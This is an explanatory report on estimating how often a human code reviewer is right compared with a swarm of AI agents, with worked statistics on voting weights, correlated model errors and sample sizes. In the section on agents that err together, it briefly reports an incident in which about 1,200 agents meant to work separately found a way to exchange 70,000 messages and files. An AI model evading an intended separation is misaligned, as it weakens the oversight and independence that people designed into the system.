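# Estimating a person's competence relative to an AI swarm, task by task and during operation

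## What does it mean to estimate a person's competence against an AI swarm?

Estimating a person's competence relative to an AI swarm means estimating, for each kind of task, how often the person is right compared with the combined answer of many AI agents judging the same tasks. The question comes up when an organisation gives people and groups of agents the same work and must decide whose answer to act on when they disagree. If it knew exactly how accurate everyone was, it could decide with a formula. But accuracy varies with the kind of task, nobody checks most of the answers, and the tasks, the person and the agents all change during the work.

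For example, a reviewer and 20 AI agents on a software team might each judge 1,000 software changes a month as safe or unsafe to release. The changes fall into 20 kinds, such as database migrations, edits to login code and updates of outside libraries, with 50 changes of each kind a month. The team later learns the right answer for one change in ten, because the change causes a failure or someone examines it thoroughly. These 100 checked outcomes a month, five for each kind, let the team score everyone's answers. The reviewer is right 80% of the time and each agent 75%, but the team does not know these figures at the start.

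Commercial code review already looks something like this. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Bugbot, a review agent from the coding-software company Cursor. Its launch version made eight parallel passes over each change, with the edits in a different order each time to encourage different lines of reasoning. It then grouped similar reports and dropped any bug that only one pass had found. Cursor has since replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides what to investigate. By January 2026, Bugbot was reviewing more than two million changes a month.

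An AI swarm here means a set of many AI agents working on the same tasks, often copies of one model or able to read each other's output. There is no settled size for a swarm. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, uses the word for large numbers of agents generally, and thinks a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that divide up a task and coordinate through a shared message board, with a verifier to check the work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents ran at once in the group that produced the company's solution to a famous open problem about the motion of fluids. Agents working on that problem sent 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI moved them to a newer version of the model partway through.

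A bigger swarm is not necessarily more competent. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that parallel agents are mainly useful for speed, and that on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly. He acknowledges that the experimental data are more limited than he would like.

### Competence, relative competence and weight

A judge's competence is the probability that the judge is right on a given kind of task at a given time. The reviewer's competence on changes of kind k at time t is p_H(k, t), and the swarm's is p_S(k, t), the probability that its combined answer is right. Relative competence is how these two probabilities compare.

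Comparing the reviewer with the swarm's combined answer means that the result depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes, as well as on each agent's accuracy. If the 20 agents, each right 75% of the time, made their mistakes independently, a majority vote with ties broken by a coin toss would be right about 99% of the time, compared with the reviewer's 80%. If all 20 always gave the same answer, the vote would be right only 75% of the time, and the reviewer would be more accurate.

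A single probability per judge also doesn't distinguish between letting an unsafe change through and holding back a safe one. A team that considers one mistake worse than the other would need two probabilities for each judge, and would have to split an already small number of checked outcomes between the two estimates.

A weight is how much one judge's answer counts when the team combines answers. If each agent has one vote and the reviewer has three, the reviewer can decide the result when the agents split 11 to 9, but not when they split 12 to 8. The classic formula gives a judge of competence p the log-odds weight ln(p/(1 − p)), but any such formula needs a value for p, and the judge's overall accuracy is often the wrong one.

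To see why, suppose there are only two kinds of change, with 500 of each a month, and the swarm's combined answer is right 75% of the time overall.

| Kind of change | Reviewer right | Swarm's combined answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Database migrations | 95% | 60% |
| Library updates | 65% | 90% |
| All changes | 80% | 75% |

A team that looks only at the bottom row follows the reviewer in every disagreement and gets 800 of the 1,000 changes right. A team that follows the reviewer on migrations and the swarm on library updates gets 475 + 450 = 925 right. Adjusting the reviewer's overall weight cannot gain the extra 125, because with only two answers to combine, a single weight for all changes makes the team always follow the reviewer or always follow the swarm.

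These numbers are illustrative, and a team would first have to find the kinds of task on which the order flips. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) models people and AI systems whose strengths lie in different regions of the task space. In its image test, the AI's training stops at about 65% accuracy, level with the human participants, so that the person still has something to contribute. Since their overall scores are then level, any gain has to come from knowing which party is better at which tasks. The paper also acknowledges that the borders of such regions are not directly observable in natural perceptual tasks. The software team has the same difficulty. It can easily sort changes by the files they touch, but it needs to sort them by whether the reviewer or the swarm handles them better, which file names don't show.

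One way around this is to predict performance from underlying abilities, as proposals to combine human and AI raters by predicted ability also do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) derives a probability distribution over a set of capabilities for each agent, specifies how heavily each activity draws on each capability, and combines the two into a score for every pairing of agent and activity. Someone still has to choose the setting in the formula that determines how far strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another. The paper acknowledges that this choice is an assumption made at the decision stage and is not established by the measurements. The resulting score ranks agents by fit but is not yet a probability of being right.

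### What the estimate is for

A team can use an estimate of competence to weight votes, choose who decides, or give someone authority to override. People tend to treat these uses as the same, although each depends on a different feature of the estimate.

Weighting votes by competence requires an estimate for each judge, and the size of the differences in competence matters. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) studies group decisions between two options in which more competent participants count for more. The gain over equal weights is modest when everyone's competence clusters around one value. It can be substantially larger when participants fall into distinct groups, because a well-informed minority then gets more influence. A lone reviewer among 20 agents is such a minority on database migrations. However, the analysis is stylised, and the paper does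 not present its procedure for assessing competence as validated, so the estimation problem remains. Combining answers also does not guarantee an improvement. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) aims to explain why 70% of human-AI teams underperform, and derives bounds on what aggregation alone can achieve.

Choosing who decides means sending each kind of change to one party and acting on that party's answer. The choice depends only on which party's estimate is higher, so estimates of 95% and 70% lead to the same choice as 81% and 80%, and an error does no harm unless it reverses the order. This also saves the reviewer's time. But if the reviewer stops looking at library updates, the team stops collecting evidence of how well the reviewer judges them, and a wrong choice can persist because there is no new evidence to correct it.

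Authority to override is a standing permission to set aside the other party's answer after seeing it. The case for giving a reviewer this authority depends on how often the reviewer is right when the two disagree, which their overall accuracies do not determine. Suppose the reviewer is right on 80% of changes and the swarm on 75%. Cases where only the reviewer is right then outnumber cases where only the swarm is right by five percentage points, however their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 35% of changes, and the reviewer is right in 20 of those 35 points, or 57%. If they disagree on only 10% of changes, the reviewer is right in 7.5 of those 10 points, or 75%. The same scores can therefore support a weak case for an override or a fairly strong one. Both calculations assume that seeing the swarm's answer does not change the reviewer's judgment.

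Organisations also assign authority without using any such figure. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that searches each proposed code change for bugs, filters out false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. Anthropic lets only a person approve the change. The research community report *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that decision authority may differ between gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. It adds that passing a decision up to a person is ineffective if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. A person's formal right to override is weak evidence that their overrides improve the outcome.

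### Estimating during operation

The easiest way to get the figures is to test the reviewer and the agents before deployment. The team gives them several hundred old changes whose outcomes it already knows, scores everyone on all of them, and fixes the weights. Online estimation instead updates the figures during operation, after each new outcome, while decisions already depend on them.

Cursor evaluates Bugbot both offline and online. Kaplan describes an offline benchmark of real code changes in which people have marked the bugs. The online measure, called the resolution rate, is the share of flagged bugs that the programmer has fixed by the time the change goes into the product. An AI model judges whether each bug was fixed, and spot checks with the programmers suggested that it classified nearly all cases correctly.

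The argument for online estimation is that test results go out of date. Cursor released eleven versions of Bugbot between July 2025 and January 2026, about one every two and a half weeks, and the resolution rate rose from 52% to more than 70% over that period. In the running example, a version with that lifespan would collect about three checked outcomes per kind of change before the next one replaced it. The agent can also change between releases. Cursor says Bugbot now turns programmers' reactions and replies, along with human reviewers' comments, into extra instructions for later runs, and has produced more than 44,000 of these rules.

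Data from operation is worse than data from a test, though. The resolution rate covers only the bugs that Bugbot flagged, not those it missed. Operational data can also measure whether people agreed with a finding rather than whether it was correct. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its review agents' findings as incorrect, but a figure like this leaves out wrong findings that nobody contested.

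### Five requirements for a robust estimator

An estimator that a team could rely on in these conditions would have to meet all of the following requirements together.

1. It works with few checked outcomes. The example supplies five a month for each kind of change. Some fields are luckier: OpenAI needed only 17 more hours to put its proof into a form that software could verify. Teams that review ordinary software changes rarely have a comparable instrument.

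2. It copes with selective and late outcomes. When the team blocks a change as unsafe, it may never find out whether the change would have done any harm, so the answer the team acts on affects which answers it can later score. A security hole may surface months after release, by which time a newer model has replaced the agents that missed it.

3. It follows change in the tasks, the person and the agents. The reviewer tires during a long day and improves over a year. The agents can change overnight with a new model, and a new product can bring in kinds of change that nobody has judged before.

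4. It allows for agents that err together. The gap between 99% and 75% for the same 20 agents comes entirely from shared mistakes, and a design that keeps agents apart does not settle the matter. Davenport recounts an incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work individually found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files. Copies of one model may also repeat each other's mistakes without exchanging a word. Bugbot's shuffled passes were an attempt to make copies reason differently, and Kaplan counts parallel passes with majority voting among the most effective early improvements, though he gives no figure for how often the passes still shared an error.

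5. It reports its own uncertainty. Four right answers out of five and 400 out of 500 both come to 80%, and a team should not act on them in the same way. Mirsky and colleagues argue that a useful model of a person has to keep track of what supports each inference, whether it is still current and how uncertain it is. They have models of people's beliefs, goals and abilities in mind generally, and they propose no specific estimator of competence.

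These requirements can conflict. An estimator that discards old outcomes to keep up with a new model has fewer to learn from. Pooling several kinds of change yields more outcomes for each estimate, but it can hide a reversal like the one between migrations and library updates.

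## What weights would be best if everyone's competence were known?

Suppose the software team knew that the reviewer is right on 80% of changes and each agent on 75%. If they made their mistakes independently, the team could calculate the best weights from these figures alone, and the reviewer would almost never affect the result. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the team would also need to know how much their mistakes overlap.

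### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a large group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each member independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, adding two members to an odd-sized group always makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

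In the proof of the first part, only votes decided by a margin of one matter, because two newcomers cannot change any other result. They correct the result if the majority was wrong and both newcomers are right, and they make it wrong if the majority was right and both newcomers are wrong. The chances of these two events are proportional to (1 − p)p² and p(1 − p)², and the first is larger whenever p is above one half.

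Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, point out that if members are right even slightly less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows. For example, if a deceptive kind of change fooled the agents so often that each was right only 45% of the time, a majority of 20 independent agents would be right only 33% of the time.

### The log-odds weight

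Majority voting weights every judge's vote equally, which wastes information when some judges are better than others. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984) showed which weights are best for independent judges of known competence. The result follows from Bayes' rule.

Take a change that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone looks at it. Judge i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct. If judge i calls the change safe, that verdict is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely for a safe change as for an unsafe one, so it multiplies the odds of "safe" by this ratio. A verdict of "unsafe" divides the odds by the same ratio. Independence allows the team to multiply the ratios for all the judges together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

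ln(odds of "safe") = (sum of wᵢ over judges who say "safe") − (sum of wᵢ over judges who say "unsafe"), where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

The change is more likely safe than unsafe exactly when this sum is positive. A vote with these weights therefore always picks the more probable answer, and no other rule can be right more often.

A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who does worse gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. Abramowitz and colleagues note that a judge's best weight does not depend on how many other judges there are or how good they are. In their example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best expert's weight is 2.2, slightly more than the other four weights combined, so the weighted vote always matches the best expert's answer. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority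 of the five.

In the running example, the reviewer's weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39, and each agent's is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10. A unanimous swarm of independent agents outweighs the reviewer by 21.97 to 1.39. Even if the agents split 11 to 9, the majority leads by two votes, or 2.20, which is still more than the reviewer's weight. The reviewer decides the result only when the agents split 10 to 10, which happens on about 1% of changes. Having the reviewer break these ties instead of a coin toss gives the team about three more right answers per 1,000 changes.

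Base rates and the relative harm of each kind of error change the decision threshold but not the weights. If 90% of changes are safe, the team adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the "safe" side before counting any votes. A warning from the reviewer alone would still leave a 69% chance that the change is safe. But if releasing an unsafe change is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one, the team should release a change only when the total exceeds ln 10 = 2.30.

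All of this requires the true probabilities, and a team that uses estimates instead loses the guarantee. The independence assumption causes trouble even when the probabilities are right. If 20 agents all call a change safe, treating them as independent puts the odds at 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, which is more confidence than anyone should have in a software change.

### When agents share mistakes

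If the 20 agents always give the same answer, hearing all of them is no more informative than hearing one. Together they get the weight of a single agent, 1.10, so the reviewer's answer is chosen because it has a weight of 1.39.

For cases in between, a common approximation converts n agents into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Here r is the average correlation between two agents' errors. To calculate it, the team writes down a 1 for each change an agent gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then correlates the agents' lists. Twenty agents with r = 0.6 count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6 votes. More agents would add very little, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.67 here.

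The formula comes from survey sampling and describes averaging, so it is the right tool for estimating the agents' average accuracy. The share of n agents that are wrong about a change has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent agents the variance is p(1 − p)/m, and setting the two equal gives the formula. Five checked database migrations give the team 100 scored answers from its 20 agents, but with r = 0.6 these are worth only about eight independent answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how treating such answers as independent can mislead. They used ten AI judges to compare two sets of responses. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

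The formula is only a rough guide to voting, which is a different calculation. With r = 0.6, it gives a unanimous swarm a weight of about 1.6 × 1.10 = 1.77, enough to overrule the reviewer. Whether that is correct depends on why the agents agree. Suppose that all the agents copy a single answer on 60% of changes and judge independently on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, but when they are unanimous they have almost certainly copied, so their verdict should get a weight of only 1.10 and the reviewer's judgment should prevail. The majority verdict in a 15 to 5 split would deserve far more trust, since such a split could only come from independent judgments.

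Now suppose the agents never copy, but some changes are easy for nearly all of them and others mislead nearly all of them. Suppose also that the share of agents who get a change right follows a beta distribution, a standard model for a probability that varies. With the same accuracy and the same correlation of 0.6, a unanimous verdict has odds of 8.5 to 1 of being right. Its weight is 2.14, so the decision should follow the swarm.

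So even exact figures for competence and correlation may not determine the best decision. The fully general rule compares how probable the whole pattern of answers would be if the change were safe with how probable it would be if the change were unsafe. Twenty-one judges can produce about two million patterns. Treating the agents as interchangeable reduces these to 42, but the team still has only 100 checked outcomes a month from which to estimate the probabilities.

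### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Models from different developers share many more mistakes than chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on the larger leaderboard, where random picks would match 13% of the time, and 60% on the smaller one, where random picks would match 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

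This measure does not work for a choice between safe and unsafe, because two judges who are both wrong then always give the same answer. Raw agreement is no better, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of two-answer questions, mostly because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It compares 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and finds that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

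Several papers from 2026 convert error correlations into effective votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 items from each of three language datasets. In the main dataset, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses was better. They used ten judges built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and separately three frontier models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, used 21 judge configurations.

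| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Using models from several companies does not reliably reduce these shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40), and Kohli found only a small difference between families. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

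Shared errors can cancel most of the benefit of voting. Kohli's nine judges would have reached about 94% accuracy in the main test if they had erred independently, even allowing for differences in item difficulty. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% under independence. This dataset counts the answer most of 100 human annotators chose as correct, so some of the errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the judges also amounted to only two effective votes on a preference benchmark with fixed answers.

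Weighting each judge's vote by measured accuracy raised the result only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges were all between 64% and 72% accurate, so such weights could help little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that voting also failed among models whose abilities differed more. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting does sometimes help, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel outperformed every one of its members.

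The effective number of votes also depends on what the votes are for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three language tasks. The usual formula gave about two effective votes. But the models reproduced the spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators would, and their deviations from human opinion were as diverse as those of 4.2 to 6.5 annotators. Hossain and colleagues warn that the usual figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

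Under the rough formula, the software team's swarm of 20 outweighs the reviewer when it is unanimous, unless r exceeds about 0.78. The averages in the table are all lower, but they are for different models or prompts, and 20 copies of one agent could easily be more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation may come from events that no forecaster could have foreseen, and the human figures come from other research. Kohli adds that correlations may differ in code review, which the study did not test.

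### Why a less accurate person can still help

Suppose the 20 agents amount to two independent votes, each right 75% of the time. The votes disagree on 37.5% of changes, and if the team settles these by coin toss, it is right 75% of the time. A reviewer then joins who is right only 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs. The log-odds weights are 1.10, 1.10 and 0.85, so any two outweigh the third. The reviewer therefore decides every disagreement and gets 70% of them right instead of the coin's 50%, which raises the team's accuracy to 82.5%. Adding more agents that only repeat one of the existing votes would not improve the team's accuracy.

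The team gains here because it can see that the swarm is divided. If it saw only the swarm's combined answer and the reviewer's, it would need another signal, such as the kind of change or each party's confidence.

In *Balancing Humans and Machines*, Zou, Liu and colleagues model a team that adds up its judges' scores. The group's accuracy depends on individual ability multiplied by a diversity factor, which rises as the correlations between members fall. With two possible answers and equally able judges, the group's ability is a single judge's ability times the square root of the effective number of votes. Twenty agents who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between their scores, reach 80% accuracy. An unlimited number of them would reach only 81%. Adding one weaker human reviewer, who is right 70% of the time, raises the 20 agents' accuracy to 84% if the reviewer's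 scores are independent of theirs. If the reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the swarm's average score, accuracy rises to 81%, about the same as adding any number of extra agents would achieve.

The figure of 0.4 is realistic for at least one task. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had people and image-recognition networks classify 4,800 noisy images. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's underlying scores and a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. They derived the condition under which a mixed pair beats both two people and two machines. With these correlations, a person who separates right from wrong labels 80% as well as the network is a better partner for it than a second network, but one who does so 75% as well is not. The condition can also fail because the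 network is too weak. Pairing a person with AlexNet, an older network, did not always do better than pairing two people. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same framework to language models, with the correlation learned from data.

How the team combines the answers also matters. For a group of five, Zou and colleagues found that two people and three machines worked best. With a fixed number of people, adding machines first raised the group's diversity and then lowered it. The decline occurs because every answer has equal weight, so the machines' shared errors eventually outweigh the people's answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that an additional AI signal cannot make decision-makers worse off if they combine it optimally with their own information, although it adds less when the two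 overlap. The same reasoning applies to adding a person.

Weaker judges can also improve groups made up entirely of AI models. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models, right 66% of the time on average, to six frontier models averaging 89%, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Some of the gain may come from counting ties as errors, which lowers the measured accuracy of a panel of six but not one of eleven. Li and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members ranked between first and sixth with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strongest models had largely duplicated one another. However, they used the correct answers to search for the replacements.

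A team can benefit from a person only in cases where the person is right and the swarm is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls these cases the opportunity. The reviewer is right on 65% of library updates and the swarm on 90%, so if their errors were independent, the opportunity would be 6.5%, or about 32 of the 500 updates a month. It could be as high as 10% if the two never erred together, and zero if the reviewer missed everything the swarm missed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few such cases, though on one dataset human and AI errors hardly overlapped. The team also has to recognise these cases. Switching to the reviewer at random would do harm, since with independent errors the reviewer would be wrong and the swarm right on 31.5% of updates. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder,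 2026) shows that if errors are negatively correlated, a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each party's information is.

Showing the reviewer the swarm's answer first can reduce the opportunity without changing the reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose the reviewer then gets 69% of the updates right when the swarm is right, and 29% when the swarm is wrong. Overall accuracy is still 65%, but the opportunity has fallen from 6.5% to 2.9%, and a team that tracks only accuracy would not notice the drop.

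## Why do scarce feedback and changing tasks make the estimate so uncertain?

The calculations so far assume that everyone's competence is known. The software team has to infer it from about 100 checked outcomes a month, or five for each kind of change. Even if competence never changed, the team would need months or years to tell similar judges apart. But competence does change, so older outcomes gradually become weaker evidence.

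### How many checked outcomes does it take?

Suppose the reviewer is right on 80% of changes and the swarm's combined answer on 75%, and both figures stay fixed. The team wants a test that meets two common standards. If the two parties were equally good, it should report a difference only 5% of the time (5% significance), and it should detect the real difference 80% of the time (80% power). If the team scores the reviewer on one set of changes and the swarm on another, each set must contain

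n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25)/0.05² ≈ 1,090 checked outcomes.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two standards. The second factor is the sum of the variances of a single scored answer from each party. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of outcomes needed.

Scoring both parties on the same changes usually takes less checking. A change that both get right, or both get wrong, adds the same amount to both scores and cannot show who is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a 2026 audit of systems that answer questions about videos, therefore treats the number of tasks that exactly one system gets right as the effective sample size. Suppose the reviewer alone is right on 15% of changes and the swarm alone on 10%. The reviewer is then the one who is right in 60% of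 the cases where exactly one of them is. Telling this 60:40 split from an even one takes about 195 such cases, so the team has to check about 780 changes.

The general formula appears in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on updating machine-learning models in production:

n ≥ (z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − δ²))²/δ².

Here ψ is the share of tasks that exactly one party gets right, δ is the gap in accuracy, and z₁ and z₂ are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before. For a gap of five points, the team needs about 310 shared tasks if ψ is 10%, 780 if it is 25%, and 1,100 if it is 35%, which is its value when the two parties' errors are independent. In that case, each party needs as many tasks as it would if the sets were separate, but the team has only one set to check instead of two.

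Pairing helps more when comparing language models with each other, because they share many mistakes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. In the example with 780 shared tasks, the factor is only 1.4. Pairing helps less when a reviewer's mistakes rarely coincide with the swarm's, so the reviewers with the most to contribute take the longest to measure.

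At 100 checked outcomes a month, collecting the 780 needed for a single overall comparison takes almost eight months. Repeating the test for all 20 kinds takes 15,600 outcomes, or 13 years. Running 20 tests also increases the chance of at least one false alarm, to 64% if the reviewer and the swarm are equally good at everything. Dividing the 5% risk among the tests keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but raises the requirement to about 1,490 outcomes per kind.

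A full year gives only 60 checked outcomes for each kind. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which compares versions of AI agents on sets of 60 tasks, calculates that a comparison of that size would detect a true five-point improvement only 7.9% of the time. If a year passed without a significant result, the team would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the two parties differ.

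The team could accept weaker evidence. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* uses a more lenient standard for adopting a new model, with a 16% risk of wrongly favouring it. That standard would reduce the number of outcomes needed from 780 to about 340. The team could also drop the test and follow whoever has the higher score. With five checked outcomes for one kind of change, the reviewer and the swarm would tie 37% of the time, and the swarm would lead 23% of the time even though the reviewer is better. After a year, the higher scorer would be the better one about 78% of the time.

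Larger gaps can be detected with fewer checked outcomes. If the reviewer is right on 95% of database migrations and the swarm on 60%, about 24 checked outcomes are enough, assuming independent errors. For library updates, where the reviewer is right on 65% and the swarm on 90%, it takes about 45. At five checked outcomes a month, that means about five months for migrations and nine for library updates.

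Small samples cause particular trouble for log-odds weights. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will get five out of five right about a third of the time, and a team that uses that raw score will give the reviewer an infinite weight. Small samples can also make estimates too low. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated the reliability of people who compare AI responses. In one dataset, most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, but some were below 0.4, mainly because those people had labelled very few examples.

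Running the swarm again on the same changes cannot replace checking more outcomes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that repeated runs reduce the error from an agent's inconsistency on a task, but not the error from variation between tasks.

### Sharing evidence between kinds of task

A team can get more out of its data by assuming that the 20 kinds of change have something in common. Hierarchical models treat the competence figures for different kinds as draws from one distribution, and estimate that distribution along with the individual figures. *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2025) describes the approach as particularly useful when there are many quantities to estimate and few data for each. In a simple version, the estimate for one kind is

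B × (score on that kind) + (1 − B) × (average over all kinds), where B = n/(n + v/τ²).

Here n is the number of checked outcomes for that kind, v = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single scored answer, and τ is the standard deviation of competence across kinds. Suppose the reviewer averages 80% and τ is five points. With five checked outcomes, B is 7%, so the estimate stays close to the overall average. Its typical error is about five points, compared with 18 points for a score based on the five outcomes alone. If τ is 15 points, B rises to 41% and the typical error is about 11 points. Pooling helps most when competence barely differs between kinds, but separate weights also matter least in that case.

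Hierarchical models are a compromise between fitting a separate model for each person or task and fitting one model for all of them. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) used data on 70 young psychiatric inpatients with autism. Seventeen of them had no recorded episodes of aggression, so it was impossible to estimate a separate model for each patient, while a single model for everyone would have ignored their differences. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI assistance for beginners, compared separate models for its five tasks with models that shared information between tasks. The researchers chose a version that shared information and allowed for each participant's skill, based on how well the models predicted data left out of the fitting.

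Pooling gives misleading estimates when a few kinds of task differ greatly from the rest. Suppose that the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the swarm 75% on 18 of the 20 kinds, but that migrations and library updates have the reversed strengths from the earlier example. Because each party's accuracy is the same on most kinds, τ is only 4.7 points for each. After one month with typical results, the pooled estimates for library updates are 79% for the reviewer and 76% for the swarm, although the swarm is actually ahead by 25 points. The team would need about 15 checked library updates, which takes three months, before the swarm's estimate rose above the reviewer's.

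Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, pools information in a different way. It estimates an ability for each judge and a difficulty for each task, so that a reviewer who happens to get a run of hard changes does not look incompetent. In its simplest form,

probability of being right = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the judge's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The log-odds weight is then simply θ − b. The reviewer's weight minus the swarm's is the difference between their abilities, which is the same for every task. This version of the model therefore cannot represent a reviewer who is better at migrations and worse at library updates, however much data the team collects.

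Richer models can account for differences between what people and machines find difficult. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that found such differences, and a model by Gor and colleagues that gives each judge several skills. That model used answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. The software team has one reviewer and 20 similar agents, a poor basis for estimating how difficult each change is for people and for machines.

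The team would need more people to judge the same changes as the agents before it could test whether difficulty differs between the two groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) runs this kind of test on questions in different languages. It uses the questions with the most stable difficulty rankings to put two languages on a common scale, then tests whether each remaining question is unusually hard in one of them. With enough human judgments, the same procedure could pick out migrations and library updates.

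Intuition is a poor substitute for this evidence. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions on four topics and to estimate how well another person or an AI system would do. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did themselves, but another person only 0.8 more, although the researchers had chosen AI systems about as accurate as the people. Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics than a person's, so a manager relying on these impressions could easily overlook a reversal in who performs better.

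### Skill ratings and CollabSkill

Skill ratings, which online games use to match players, can separate the contributions of people who work in different teams. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, adapted them to people working with AI agents. They paired 93 freelancers with five agents for 386 sessions of professional work, and AI graders scored each result from 0 to 100. The model is

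score = agent's skill + person's skill + noise.

The model starts with a rough estimate of each person's and each agent's skill, along with its uncertainty. If a person and an agent score higher together than expected, both estimates rise, and the more uncertain one rises further. Because the same people worked with several agents, the model can separate the person's contribution to each score from the agent's. It then ranks everyone by estimated skill minus three standard deviations, which prevents someone with only a few sessions from reaching the top by luck.

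Claude Code scored higher than Codex in CollabSkill, but lower when the agents did the same tasks without people. Performance in a team and independent judgment are thus poor guides to each other. CollabSkill measures how much a person adds when working with an agent, but a software team that combines independent verdicts needs to know how often the reviewer is right.

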